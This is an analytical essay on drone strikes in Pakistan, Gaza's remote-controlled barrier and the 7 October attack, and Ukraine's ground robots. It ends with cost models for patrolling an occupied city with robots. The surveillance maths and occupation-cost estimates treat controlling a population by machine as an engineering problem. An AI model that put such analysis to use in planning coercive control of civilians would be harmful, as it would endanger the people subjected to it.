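They found that militants attacked civilians less in weeks with a strike. An agency had 0.88 attacks a week on average, but 0.68 in weeks when drones struck it. Their model also predicts that one more strike a week would cut the number of people killed or injured in attacks from 2.77 to 1.73, though they say this probably overstates what drones could do. They found no increase in attacks in areas up to 150 kilometres away. The effect may have lasted only a week. Attacks neither clearly fell further nor clearly rebounded in later weeks, so militants do not seem to have simply postponed them.

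In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, Mir and Moore (2019) studied the whole programme instead of single strikes. They compared the areas where Pakistan let American drones fly with areas where it did not. In the year before the programme, the affected area had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. The programme reduced these monthly figures by 9 to 13 attacks and 51 to 86 casualties, roughly half or more.

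The strikes killed too few people and destroyed too little equipment to explain such a large fall. Mir and Moore attribute much of it to fear. Fighters stopped travelling and talking to each other because either could reveal them, and they began to suspect one another of spying. Some surviving members told Mir that fighters deserted and that their groups had trouble using new recruits because any of them might be an informer.

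This may explain why Johnston and Sarbahi found a smaller effect. If fighters feared the drones overhead all the time, they would also attack less in weeks without a strike, and comparing weeks with and without strikes would miss most of the benefit.

Mir found no noticeable rise in local recruitment to armed groups, though critics of the campaign often argued that civilian deaths drove the victims' relatives to join. The political scientist Aqil Shah reached a conclusion similar to Mir's from interviews in Pakistan, according to Butt (2019). Mir and Shah both relied heavily on what people were willing to tell them, since nobody has good data on recruitment.

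### More violence after leaders died, and in the cities

Rigterink examined what happened after strikes on leaders by comparing groups whose leaders were killed with groups whose leaders survived. The data cover 13 groups from 2004 to 2015 and include 45 strikes aimed at recognised leaders, of which 15 killed the leader. The comparison is fair because the other strikes failed mostly by chance, for instance because the leader had just left the house.

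In the second month after a drone strike killed its leader, a group carried out 48 percent more attacks than it would have if the strike had missed him. The increase was 70 percent in the third month and 53 percent in the sixth. In the other months the difference could have been chance, and after about seven months it disappeared. Rigterink argues that leaders often restrain their fighters because they know that killing civilians loses the group support. A new leader has less authority, and hiding from drones makes it harder for him to give orders. Attacks on civilians and attacks that nobody claimed both increased, and groups became more likely to split.

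The result has a serious weakness because it disappears when attacks by al-Qaeda's branches in places such as Iraq and Yemen are excluded. Those branches carried out more than 1,800 attacks in the period, compared with 30 by al-Qaeda itself. Rigterink defends including the branches because leaders in Pakistan tried to direct them, but their attacks may have had more to do with local wars.

Gartzke and Walsh (2022), in *The drawbacks of drones*, found that strikes that killed militants led to more attacks on civilians in Pakistan's cities and did not reduce attacks on the government. They argue that fighters fled to cities, where the state was stronger and the terrain unfamiliar, so they chose easier targets. They also found that civilian deaths from drones had no discernible effect on terrorism.

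Mahmood and Jetter (2019) also found that the strikes did harm. They studied 420 strikes from 2006 to 2016, using wind as a natural experiment. Wind affects whether drones can strike but gives militants no obvious reason to attack, so a link between calm weather and later terrorism would suggest that the strikes contributed to it. Mahmood and Jetter attribute 16 percent of terrorism in Pakistan to the strikes. The method works only if wind doesn't also affect the militants, for example by making it harder for them to travel.

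Most of these results are compatible. Attacks could fall in Waziristan while they rose in Karachi, which is far beyond the 150 kilometres that Johnston and Sarbahi checked. Rigterink's comparison also doesn't measure the value of having drones overhead, because the groups whose leaders survived were living under drones too.

The studies disagree about the effect of killing leaders. Johnston and Sarbahi found that it reduced attacks, but they looked at the tribal areas in the week of the strike, while Rigterink followed each group's attacks worldwide for months. Johnston and Sarbahi also used a broader list of leaders. Rigterink found that a reference project at Stanford University recognised as leaders only about a third of the men described that way in strike reports.

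Researchers have not settled whether the strikes made Pakistan as a whole safer. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2022) found that armed drone programmes in 18 countries were associated with significantly less terrorism. But several of those governments flew drones over their own territory, where they also had soldiers and police.

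### Suppressing, defeating and governing

There is good evidence that drones can suppress an armed group. While drones were overhead, fighters in the tribal areas moved and communicated less and carried out fewer attacks there. The groups also lost bases and many experienced members.

There is much less evidence that drones can defeat a group. The closest example is al-Qaeda. By August 2014, strikes in Pakistan had killed 38 of its senior figures, and an organisation of a few hundred foreigners could not easily replace them. American drones also killed the Pakistani Taliban's first three leaders, in 2009, 2013 and 2018, but that group recruited locally and recovered.

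The Pakistani Taliban lost its territory in Pakistan mainly to the Pakistani army. The army's 2014 offensive in North Waziristan drove out most of the remaining fighters, along with around a million civilians. Mir, who thinks the drone campaign worked, says that Pakistan's ground operations consolidated the campaign's gains and that strikes alone would not stabilise a country with a weaker government. The fighters crossed into Afghanistan, where American drones killed the group's third leader. His successor, Noor Wali Mehsud, brought several splinter groups back together from 2020. After the Afghan Taliban took Kabul in 2021, the Pakistani Taliban had a friendly government across the border, and its attacks in Pakistan rose steeply. United Nations monitors estimated in 2024 that the group had 6,000 to 6,500 fighters in Afghanistan.

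On 9 October 2025 Pakistan bombed Kabul in an attempt to kill Mehsud. According to Afghan Eye's *Pakistan's Forever War on Afghanistan* (2026), which blames Pakistan's army for the conflict, Mehsud appeared in a video within days. The strike set off fighting along the border, and a ceasefire that October lasted only a few months. More than twenty years after the first American strike, the Pakistani Taliban was strong enough to help cause a war between two states.

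Drones did only parts of two of the five tasks of rule in the tribal areas, and nobody expected them to govern. They did some of the finding out, by tracking a few thousand men among three million people, and they enforced only by killing. They could not arrest, question or release anyone, and they did nothing to keep the peace between neighbours or run schools. When Pakistan merged the area into a neighbouring province in 2018, it began to introduce ordinary courts and police.

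The strikes sometimes damaged what local government there was. In March 2011 missiles killed about 40 people at a meeting in Datta Khel that elders had called to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. American officials said the dead were militants, but residents and Pakistani officials said most were civilians. From the air, armed men meeting to settle a dispute may look much the same as armed men planning an attack.

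Villagers in Waziristan could not be sure which visitor or gathering might bring a missile. This uncertainty is a problem for anyone who wants to rule by threat, because people can obey only if they know what the ruler wants and expect to be safe when they do it. A driver who stops at a checkpoint, for example, knows what the soldier wants.

Some residents still supported the strikes. A researcher who interviewed people from all seven tribal agencies for War on the Rocks found that hatred of the Pakistani Taliban's brutality often turned into support for drones. During a pause in American strikes, Pakistani jets and artillery attacked the town of Mir Ali. Some residents then preferred drones because they at least aimed at particular people, according to Geographical Imaginations' *The Federal Administration of Military Violence*. Preferring drones to militants or shelling does not mean that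 these residents would have accepted the United States as their government.

### What constant surveillance would change

The CIA never had enough drones to watch everyone. If Mir and Moore are right that fear of being seen did much of the work, cheap autonomous drones should suppress armed groups more effectively. Suppose drones watch a share *c* of all journeys in an area, chosen at random, and a fighter makes *n* journeys. The chance that nobody sees any of them is

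*(1 − c)ⁿ*

Someone who makes ten journeys has a 35 percent chance of never being seen if a tenth of journeys are watched, and about a one in a thousand chance if half are.

However, drone operators can see a man without knowing who he is. Suppose that 5,000 of three million people are fighters, and that software classifies 99 percent of people correctly. It would flag 4,950 fighters and almost 30,000 others, so only one flagged person in seven would be a fighter. Informants and Pakistani files helped by giving the Americans a short list to begin with. AI could shorten the list too, and an occupier could force everyone to register. But fighters in Pakistan learned to avoid phones and meetings, which leaves less data for software to analyze.

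Such errors would matter less if the machine could do something milder than kill. A patrol robot that stopped the 35,000 people on the list and checked their papers would annoy many of them, but most would be free to go home afterwards. Robots on the ground are therefore more important for occupation than better drones.

Constant surveillance would also affect people outside the armed groups. In Yemen, phone calls within 15 miles of a drone strike doubled in the first hour afterward, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision*, which attributes the disruption to fear that an unseen weapon may return. An occupier that wants farmers to go to market would have to convince them that the drones overhead won't harm them.

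An occupier could watch cities as closely as mountains, which would make it harder for fighters to move into them as they did in Pakistan. It could not watch a neighbouring country this way without that government's consent or a wider war. The Pakistani Taliban survived because its fighters had somewhere else to go, and they would still have had this option if drones had been cheaper.

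## Gaza's barrier, 2005 to 2023: sensors and remote guns in place of a garrison

Unlike the CIA, which could watch Pakistan's tribal areas only where Pakistan let its drones fly, Israel needed no permission to watch Gaza, a strip about 40 kilometres long on its own border. In 2005 Israel withdrew its soldiers and more than 8,000 settlers from the strip, and for the next 18 years it controlled the territory mostly from outside. It ran all the crossings except the one into Egypt, patrolled the coast and flew over Gaza whenever it wanted.

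Hamas, an Islamist movement that Israel and many Western governments class as a terrorist group, won the Palestinian election of 2006 and seized Gaza the next year. From then on its officials and police ran the territory. Of the five tasks of rule, Israel did much of the finding out and some of the enforcing, and left most of the rest to Hamas. Gaza is therefore a test only of whether sensors and remotely operated guns can replace soldiers along a line, not of whether machines could govern people.

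### How few soldiers the barrier needed

Israel watched the whole strip with drones, satellites and balloons, and monitored its phone and internet traffic, which had to pass through Israel, according to New Lines Magazine's *How changes in the Israeli military led to the failure*. At the Nahal Oz base near the border, soldiers in a windowless room watched live video around the clock. Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) describes a watch post with a camera and a machine gun, both operated by soldiers in a room a couple of miles away.

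In December 2021 Israel completed a new barrier 65 kilometres long. It had a fence more than six metres high, an underground wall with sensors to detect tunnels, and hundreds of cameras, radars and other sensors, according to Ynet's *Israel announces completion of underground Gaza border barrier*. It cost 1.1 billion dollars (Shoval and Egorov 2021, *Israel completes 'reality-changing' Gaza security barrier*), less than a thirtieth of what the Pentagon spent on Afghanistan in 2018.

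Ynet's *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave* reports that 671 soldiers were on duty around Gaza on the morning of 7 October 2023. Middle East Eye cites reports of 767. Gaza had more than two million inhabitants, so either figure comes to roughly 0.3 soldiers per thousand. The planners' ratio of 20 per thousand would have required over 40,000. This comparison overstates how much the barrier reduced the need for soldiers, because those on duty did no policing inside Gaza and the count leaves out pilots, intelligence staff and troops elsewhere in Israel. Many soldiers were also at home for a holiday that day.

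Remote control had never been enough. Israel sent ground troops into Gaza in 2009 and 2014, and Hamas kept firing rockets over the fence. But after an 11-day war in May 2021, the military concluded that the underground wall had reduced infiltration to a minimum, according to the German broadcaster DW.

### The attack of 7 October 2023

At 6:29 a.m. on October 7, 2023, Hamas began firing thousands of rockets. About 5,500 attackers then crossed into Israel, most of them through 114 breaches in the fence, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. DW reports that a military official later told journalists the army "did not even imagine such a scenario". The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

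The attackers put many of the cameras and remote guns out of action early on. Three observation balloons, meant as a second line of surveillance, had stopped working for unknown reasons, according to Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology*. Many of the local commanders were dead within half an hour. According to the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*, the military's first official report, published in early 2025, concluded that the Gaza Division, which was responsible for the border, was "effectively defeated for several hours" and could no longer properly understand what was happening.

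The base at Nahal Oz had 162 soldiers that day, about half the weekday number, and a single sentry at the perimeter. The military had allowed weekend leave on this scale for five years because it assumed an attack would come on a weekday. The lookouts spotted the first attackers within two minutes of the opening barrage and kept reporting their approach. The base had fallen by nine o'clock. Fifty-three soldiers died there, 16 of them lookouts, according to Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*. The guns on the fence had kept their operators out of the line of fire, but the operators' base was barely guarded and only a few hundred yards from the border.

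### Failed links or failed judgement

Many people blamed the technology at first. Carchidi (2023), in *The October 7 Hamas attack*, asked two weeks later whether the army had relied on it too heavily. The argument is that soldiers spread along a line rarely all fail together, whereas cameras and remote guns can, because they share communication links and control rooms. If a line has *n* posts, each post fails on a given night with probability *p*, and a link that all of them need fails with probability *q*, the chance of losing every post is roughly

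*q + pⁿ*

If ten posts each fail one night in ten, independently of each other, the chance that all ten fail on the same night is one in ten billion. But if the link they share fails one night in a thousand, the whole line fails about once in three years, and adding more posts doesn't help. An enemy who knows about the link can also choose which night the line fails by attacking the link.

Soldiers also need communications, but they can act without them, whereas a remote gun can't fire without its operator. On 7 October, many Israeli soldiers and officers went to the fighting without waiting for orders.

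The military's own inquiries put most of the blame on people. In November 2025 a committee under the reserve general Sami Turgeman named six causes, which Israel National News lists. They include a mistaken picture of Hamas, poor intelligence work and bad decisions about deploying forces that night. None of the six is a failure of equipment. The committee found that the military already had high-quality information that could have led to an alert:

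- It had obtained Hamas's plan for a mass invasion in 2022. Intelligence officers had been dismissing evidence of such a plan as unrealistic since 2018.
- Lookouts had noticed signs of enemy activity well before the war.
- In the months before the attack, some analysts began to think that Hamas was preparing to carry out the plan. Their assessment never reached the senior officials in military intelligence.
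- Five warning signs appeared the night before. Commanders discussed them and decided not to raise the readiness of the 671 soldiers, 157 of whom died the next day, according to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*.

The official report found that nobody had seriously discussed the question "What if we are wrong?"

The second explanation accounts for more of the disaster. Even with every camera and gun working, 671 soldiers would have faced some 5,500 attackers. The lookouts at Nahal Oz saw the attackers coming in time to report it, but too few soldiers were nearby to stop them. The loss of the links helps explain why the army then took hours to learn where the attackers were and days to clear them all out.

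The barrier probably also contributed to the bad judgement, because it made a small force look sufficient. It had made tunnels much harder to use, but the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, was still worried about them that night. Hamas used no tunnels in the attack, yet even after it began, Halevi's first question to the division commander was about a possible tunnel, according to Israel National News.

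One inquiry judged the number of soldiers reasonable, given that nobody considered a large invasion realistic, but Turgeman's committee counted the deployment among the causes. The military was investigating itself in all of the inquiries, and the committee found a few of the 25 earlier investigations unsatisfactory. Israel Hayom's *Inside Oct. 7's fateful hours* (2025) reports that the officer who examined the operations division's conduct on the night before the attack held a post parallel to the division head's. None of the inquiries covered the government's decisions.

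An occupier with cheap robots could avoid some of these failures. Robots don't need holiday leave, so it could keep thousands in reserve. How many would work on the day depends on how often they break down, and Ukraine offers better evidence on that. Robots able to act alone would not all stop when a link failed. But they would have to decide for themselves whom to shoot, and on 7 October the Israeli air force had great difficulty telling soldiers, civilians and attackers apart. AI might have taken the lookouts' reports more seriously than their superiors did, or it might have learned from years of relative quiet that such reports usually come to nothing.

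### Soldiers, militias and the Yellow Line

Israel responded with an air and ground war that lasted two years. Gaza's health authorities, which Hamas runs, put the number of Palestinians killed since October 2023 at 74,702 (Xinhua, *Israel announces ground operation beyond Gaza ceasefire line*, 2026). A ceasefire in October 2025 left Israeli troops holding 53 percent of the strip, behind a boundary called the Yellow Line, which they have since moved forward. The UN human rights office put the Israeli-held share at 70 percent in October 2026 (deHahn, *Gaza ethnic cleansing concerns rise with expanding Israeli occupation*, 2026). *Israeli military begins a new thrust in Gaza, witnesses say* (al-Mughrabi, 2026) put it at two-thirds in November.

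The Israeli army now prefers holding ground to watching it from behind a fence. *IDF advances Yellow Line deeper into Gaza, Palestinian reports say* (Ben Kimon and Halabi, 2026) describes two divisions and about 30 outposts inside Gaza, which must be many times the force of 2023. Israel is doing the same in Lebanon and Syria. Since the war began, it has added about 40,000 reservists and 30 battalions across all fronts and extended compulsory service to 32 months. Ben Kimon and Halabi write that the question is now how long the army can keep this up, and with how many troops.

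Israel has also recruited local help. It gives weapons, money and protection to Palestinian militias opposed to Hamas, according to a Haaretz investigation summarised in Arab News' *What do we know about the Israeli-backed Palestinian militias* (2026). The first militia appeared in southern Gaza in May 2024. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli security establishment divided on future of armed Bedouin clans in Gaza* explains that armed clans have helped to guard the Yellow Line and to find weapons and tunnels. So even with some of the world's best surveillance, and now with thousands of soldiers in Gaza, the Israeli army still found local people useful for gathering information, as the Americans had in Iraq.

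Such allies bring their own quarrels. *Le milizie di Gaza al servizio di Israele* (Michaeli, Kubovich and Khoury, 2026) describes Israeli soldiers who were sent on a "coordinated activity" with a militia in Khan Younis and realised only afterwards that they had watched it settle an internal dispute. A plan to disarm the militias and bar their members from Gaza's future security forces may also end Israel's experiment with them, according to *Israel's Gaza militia experiment nears its end* (Milshtein, 2026). Anyone thinking of joining has to consider what will happen to him once Israel no longer needs him, much as Afghan officers did in 2021.

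Soldiers enforce the Yellow Line by shooting, and yellow concrete blocks mark parts of it. Between the ceasefire and early April 2026, the UN verified that Israeli attacks near the army's positions had killed 196 Palestinians, 43 of them children. Many were reportedly crossing areas with no clear markings, according to OCHA's *Expansion of areas under Israeli control in Gaza endangers civilians*. The UN human rights office fears that troops are shooting civilians merely for coming close, which would be a war crime. The Israeli military says it fires there to stop militant threats, according to Arab News' *UN raises alarm over Israel's killings of Gazan civilians near armistice line*. Like the villagers in Waziristan, people nearby can't be sure how to stay safe, because the line moves. A robot could warn people before firing if its owner chose to have it do so.

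Israel is adding obstacles as well as soldiers. On 1 December 2026 the army said it had finished a trench and embankment along the southern part of the Yellow Line, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF fortifies Gaza's Yellow Line with new defensive barrier*. Two weeks earlier, Israeli tanks had crossed the line in central Gaza to destroy what the military called Hamas infrastructure. Israel's security cabinet has approved the entry of an international stabilisation force.

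UN News (2026) reports that most of the land on the Israeli side is closed to residents, so most Gazans live in the remaining third of the strip, where Hamas has been trying to re-establish control. Israel has two divisions inside the strip, but residents have left most of the land it holds, so it has little to administer there.

### Whether control from outside is occupation

Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, a territory is occupied when it is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army". Lawyers call the modern version of this test effective control. Much depends on the answer, because an occupying power has to keep order and ensure that the population's basic needs are met. (Whether it may keep the land is a separate matter, governed by the ban on acquiring territory by force.)

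Israel argues that its occupation of Gaza ended in 2005. It had no soldiers stationed inside, and Hamas collected taxes and ran the courts. Israel's Supreme Court accepted this argument in 2008. The strongest point in its favor is that a state which can't give orders to the local police can hardly be responsible for public order. The UN and many lawyers replied that Israel still decided what entered and left by land, sea and air, and could send its army back in at any time.

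The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, addressed the dispute in a non-binding advisory opinion in July 2024. By eleven votes to four, the judges found Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory unlawful. On Gaza, they reasoned that an occupier that withdraws its troops may keep some of its obligations if it can still exercise parts of its authority and does so. According to the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Obligations of Israel Advisory Opinion*, Israel had kept a form of remote control, and its duties after 2005 were "commensurate with the degree of its effective control".

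This replaces a yes-or-no test with a sliding scale, which fits the facts better but is harder to apply. A state that controls the crossings clearly has to let medicine through, but it is much less clear whether it also has to pay the doctors. The judges did not plainly state whether Gaza had remained occupied. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the opinion is best read as suggesting that it had, partly because the Court treated all the Palestinian territories as a single unit. In a second opinion, in October 2025, the Court treated Israel as an occupying power in Gaza. Israel rejects both opinions.

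A territory held by machines would raise the same question. If the law required soldiers on the ground, an occupier could escape its duties by sending robots instead. Under the Court's approach, a power's duties to the population would grow as its machines did more of the governing, so a power whose AI issued permits and whose robots made arrests would have most of an occupier's duties. But the Court was considering a state that had established its authority with troops before withdrawing them. A power that had used only drones and sensors from the start could argue that it had never established authority there.

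## Ground robots in Ukraine: what machines on patrol cost to run and replace

Patrolling a city takes machines that can move around it, unlike the remote guns Israel fixed to Gaza's fence. Ukraine has used far more mobile ground robots in war than anyone else. Most are small vehicles on wheels or tracks, and an operator several kilometres away steers each one by video.

The Ukrainian army counted 31,398 robot missions in October 2026, more than four times as many as in January (Farrell 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). Units have good reason to log successful missions because each one earns them points to spend on equipment, and nobody publishes a matching count of failures.

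### How far robots have replaced soldiers

Ukrainian industry delivered about 2,000 ground robots in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. By July 2026 the defence ministry had contracted for over 22,000 more (24 Канал's *Более 16 600 миссий за июнь* (2026)). President Zelensky's target for 2026 is over 50,000, which LB.ua's *UGVs under the spotlight* (2026) described as doubtful in May.

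The robots mostly haul supplies. Cheap aerial drones can hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front, so lorries can't reach the forward positions. Carrying 500 kilograms there by hand takes up to ten soldiers, while one robot can carry the same load and make several trips in a night (UNITED24 Media, *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*). The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later (Bidochko, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, 2026). A battalion commander estimated in November that robots handled about 80 percent of frontline supply for the Third Army Corps (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*, 2026).

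These are among the best-equipped units in the army. One platoon commander told LB.ua that only about 10 of roughly 100 brigades use robots well. The founder of the Third Army Corps' robot school thought robots met about 10% of the army's supply and evacuation needs, and less than 1% of its engineering and attack needs.

Robots also fetch the wounded, who wait a week on average for evacuation, according to CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline*. In one case a drone killed the driver of an armoured vehicle sent for a casualty, and six more soldiers were injured in later attempts to reach the same man. Another soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. His comrades lost six robots trying to rescue him and got him out with the seventh. Robots now carry out all of the 3rd Assault Brigade's battlefield evacuations, Bidochko writes.

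The robots do much less guarding and fighting. Combat makes up only 2 percent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks. One robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for about 45 days (Lowy Institute, *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*), and robots have captured at least one Russian position without infantry. But when Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with no soldiers, Russian drones defeated them (Axe 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

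Three Russian soldiers surrendered to a robot near Lyman in January 2026. Those soldiers had decided to cooperate, but police often have to arrest people who haven't, and a tracked robot armed with a machine gun can't search a man, handcuff him or bring him down four flights of stairs.

So far the robots have let military personnel work from cover but have not reduced their number, according to KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026). The commander of the Third Army Corps expects units with robots to need up to 30 percent fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026. A reported 30 percent reduction in casualties deserves some caution, because the Modern War Institute says the General Staff has observed it, whereas Bidochko traces it to a 2024 General Staff model of what systematic use of robots could achieve.

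### How long a robot lasts

Near Kupiansk, robots that used to complete 12 to 15 missions now last three or four, a unit commander says in Mukhina (2026), *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”*. If a robot runs the same risk *q* of destruction on every mission, it lasts on average

*1 / q*

missions. The commander's figures therefore imply that the risk per mission rose from about 7 or 8 percent to between 25 and 33 percent, because of mines and aerial drones.

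The share of missions that succeed varies just as widely. One officer told the Lowy Institute that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five. Asia Times reported that a soldier, after a lucky evacuation along an open road, guessed that 95 out of 100 such trips would fail. Both men were describing bad routes, so neither figure is an average for the army.

If Ukraine receives 50,000 robots this year and loses them as fast as they arrive, October's missions average roughly seven or eight per robot lost nationally. The true figure is probably higher, since the fleet seems to be growing and deliveries may fall short. The head of the manufacturer Tencore said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day. The platoon commander quoted by LB.ua considers losing 30 a month a good result for a brigade that handles its own supply.

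Russia's losses are harder to establish. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) also reports a separate tally by the Ukrainian General Staff of only 3,213 for the whole war. Ukraine says the losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs again. An occupier that ran short of robots would likewise have to send people back onto the streets or give up the posts.

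### What stops the machines

In operators' accounts, the radio link is the most common point of failure. Many early robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes now run 15 to 20. Units switch between radio, fibre-optic cable, relays on aerial drones and Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. One evacuation took two and a half hours because the Starlink connection dropped every five metres. Since mid-2026 Russia has fielded jammers designed to flood the frequencies that Starlink terminals use.

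*Networked for War* describes the same problem in Afghanistan in 2013, where its author drove a bomb-disposal robot. His team's robot failed most often because it lost contact behind buildings and in ditches, and the team leader then had to disarm the bomb by hand. An occupier could put transmitters on every roof in a city, but would have to guard them.

Power is a smaller problem. One new model can travel for 12 hours without stopping, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's VATAG Ground Robot Can Now Travel for Up to 12 Hours*, which appears to give the maker's own figures. A Ukrainian soldier told the Lowy Institute that his unit's robot was used much less than that, moving for 88.5 hours over 18 trips in a month, or about three hours a day.

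In Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine's black soil*, a commander explains that mud clogs wheels and that many robots that passed their tests struggle at the front. Paved streets would help, but cities also have stairs, kerbs, rubble and locked doors. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that infantry can climb, jump or wade past obstacles that stop robots.

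Driving and firing shake bolts loose and damage electronics, so technicians have to inspect a robot after every deployment. Ukrainian battalions have workshops of 10 to 12 people who repair machines within hours, make parts and change radio frequencies. They are short of welders, electricians, mechanics and radio engineers. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American teams shipped broken bomb-disposal robots back to Massachusetts.

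Ukraine's tax exemption for ground robots lapsed on 1 January 2026, raising their price by 20 percent. Some units told LB.ua they then went four or five months without new machines.

A robot that breaks down on the road also has to be recovered. Isegoria's *If they ran 100 missions like that, 95 would fail* describes a unit that converted one robot into a tow vehicle, called Mr. Hook, to pull out robots whose tracks have caught on cables or debris. In a hostile city, people could strip a stranded robot for parts within minutes, or insurgents could wait beside it for the recovery team.

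Autonomy would help most with the radio links. A robot that can navigate without GPS and carry on, or return, after losing contact is much harder to stop by jamming. Autonomy would also let one person supervise several machines. But the robots would still need charging, maintenance and new motors, and software can help with mud only by choosing a better route. Ukraine is still at an early stage with autonomy. The head of Ark Robotics, a manufacturer, estimates that no more than 1 percent of the systems in combat are truly autonomous.

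For now, each additional machine generally needs another operator. Kyiv Post reports that a scout drone checks the route ahead of an evacuation robot, often with armed drones overhead. A single trip may therefore occupy several crews.

### Robots on police duty

Hangzhou, in eastern China, put 15 humanoid robots on traffic duty in May 2026 (Popa, 2026, *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*). They direct cars and detect violations, while human officers enforce the rules. According to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a robot 1.88 metres tall politely warns cyclists who aren't wearing helmets, but it has no gun or power of arrest.

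The city is also testing a walking model, which patrolled at its marathon on 1 November. It can climb steps 25 centimetres high and answer visitors' questions in several languages, but it does not issue fines. Its top speed is 1.5 metres a second (InternetUA's *Помічники поліції. У Китаї гуманоїдні роботи допомагають регулювати рух* (2026)), which is slower than a jog.

Armed robots have appeared in policing, but under close human control. In 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. In 2022 the Associated Press reported that Israel had mounted remote-controlled guns above a refugee camp and in the city of Hebron, both in the occupied West Bank. The guns can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at protesters. These fixed guns come closest to robotic enforcement against an occupied population, but soldiers still carry out patrols,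 questioning and arrests.

### What it would cost to patrol a city of one million

At the planners' ratio of 20 per thousand, a city of one million needs 20,000 soldiers and police. Suppose that they keep 5,000 posts and patrols going day and night, and that robots take over all of these. The number of robots is then

*fleet = posts × 24 / (hours on duty a day × share fit for duty)*

Most of the inputs are assumptions, because nobody has run such a force.

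| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and patrols | 5,000 | Assumption |
| Police per post | 4 | Assumption; 42 hours a week each, with no leave |
| Hours on duty per robot | 12 a day | Assumption; within the range the VATAG's maker gives |
| Share fit for duty | 70% | Assumption |
| Robots lost | 3% of the fleet a month | Assumption for a fairly quiet city |
| Price | $50,000 | A manufacturer's figure for an armed robot |
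| Technicians | 1 per 10 robots | Assumption |
| Parts and power | 10% of the fleet's price a year | Assumption |
| Yearly cost of each officer, operator or technician | $100,000 | Assumption for staff from a rich country |

The company DevDroid says its average robot costs $30,000 and one with a heavy machine gun costs $50,000, according to *Ukraine's land robots are revolutionising the shapeshifting war with Russia*. Typical robots cost less. KSE Institute estimates Ukrainian output in 2025 at $252 million, which works out to about $17,000 for each of the 15,000 robots delivered, although the institute calls its market figures conservative.

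With these inputs, the occupier needs a fleet of about 14,300 robots to keep 10,000 working. The fleet costs about $710 million to buy, and the occupier has to replace about 5,100 robots a year and employ 1,430 technicians. The table shows the yearly cost after the first purchase and the effect of changing one or two inputs.

| Force | Staff | Robots replaced a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
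| Human police from abroad | 20,000 | none | $2.0 billion |
| Robots, one operator for each on duty | 21,430 | 5,100 | $2.5 billion |
| Robots, one operator for ten | 3,430 | 5,100 | $0.7 billion |
| One operator for ten, each robot working 88.5 hours a month | about 6,100 | 14,800 | $1.6 billion |
| One operator for ten, 15% of the fleet lost a month | 3,430 | 25,700 | $1.7 billion |
| One operator for ten, robots lasting 12 to 15 missions | 3,430 | about 660,000 | $33 billion |

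If every robot on duty needs its own operator, the robots save no labour. Staffing 5,000 screens day and night takes 20,000 people, as many as staffing 5,000 police posts. The operators would be safer than police, but the occupier would pay for both them and the robots. Most of the saving in the third row comes from software that lets one person watch ten machines, and Ukraine does not yet have such software in wide use.

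Once the occupier has that software, the total cost depends most on how long a robot lasts. The assumed loss rate of 3 percent a month gives each robot about 8,500 hours on duty. The last row instead assumes about 66 hours, based on the 12 to 15 missions that robots once completed near Kupiansk and the other unit's average trip of nearly five hours. If each robot lasted only three or four missions, the city would use up two and a half million robots a year. The price of a robot and the share fit for duty affect the total far less. Cutting the price from $50,000 to $17,000 saves about $220 million a year in the quiet city.

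No occupied city would be as dangerous for robots as the front at Kupiansk, where an army with its own drone factories is hunting them. With one operator for ten machines, robots remain cheaper than imported police until the occupier loses about 18 percent of its fleet a month, or 87 robots a day. The whole of Iraq had about 100 bomb incidents a day in mid-2007, and many of them destroyed nothing. Insurgents with cheap drones might do more damage, but they would have to keep it up in one city for years. On cost alone, robots that need little supervision look like a better choice than imported police.

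Robots look much worse when compared with local police. At the $300 a month that the Americans paid most of the Sons of Iraq, 20,000 local guards would cost $72 million a year, about a ninth of the cheapest robot force in the table. An occupier that can find willing collaborators has no financial reason to replace them with robots. At the 2011 rate for Afghanistan, 20,000 American soldiers would cost $22 billion a year, but that rate includes aircraft, bases and a long supply line, some of which a robot force would also need.

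The calculation also favors robots by assuming that they can do everything a policeman does at a post. Today's machines can watch, warn, carry loads and shoot, but an occupier would need people to arrest and search suspects. Without them, it would have few options between warning someone and shooting them. Keeping 2,000 officers for this work would add $200 million a year.

### If robots build and repair robots

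Suppose automated factories cut the price of a robot to $5,000, robots do all the repairs, and one person can supervise a hundred machines. These are guesses about technology that does not exist yet. The yearly cost in the quiet city would then fall to about $53 million, less than the local guards' pay, and 200 supervisors would replace 20,000 police. Even if the occupier lost 15 percent of its fleet every month, it would pay only about $160 million a year.

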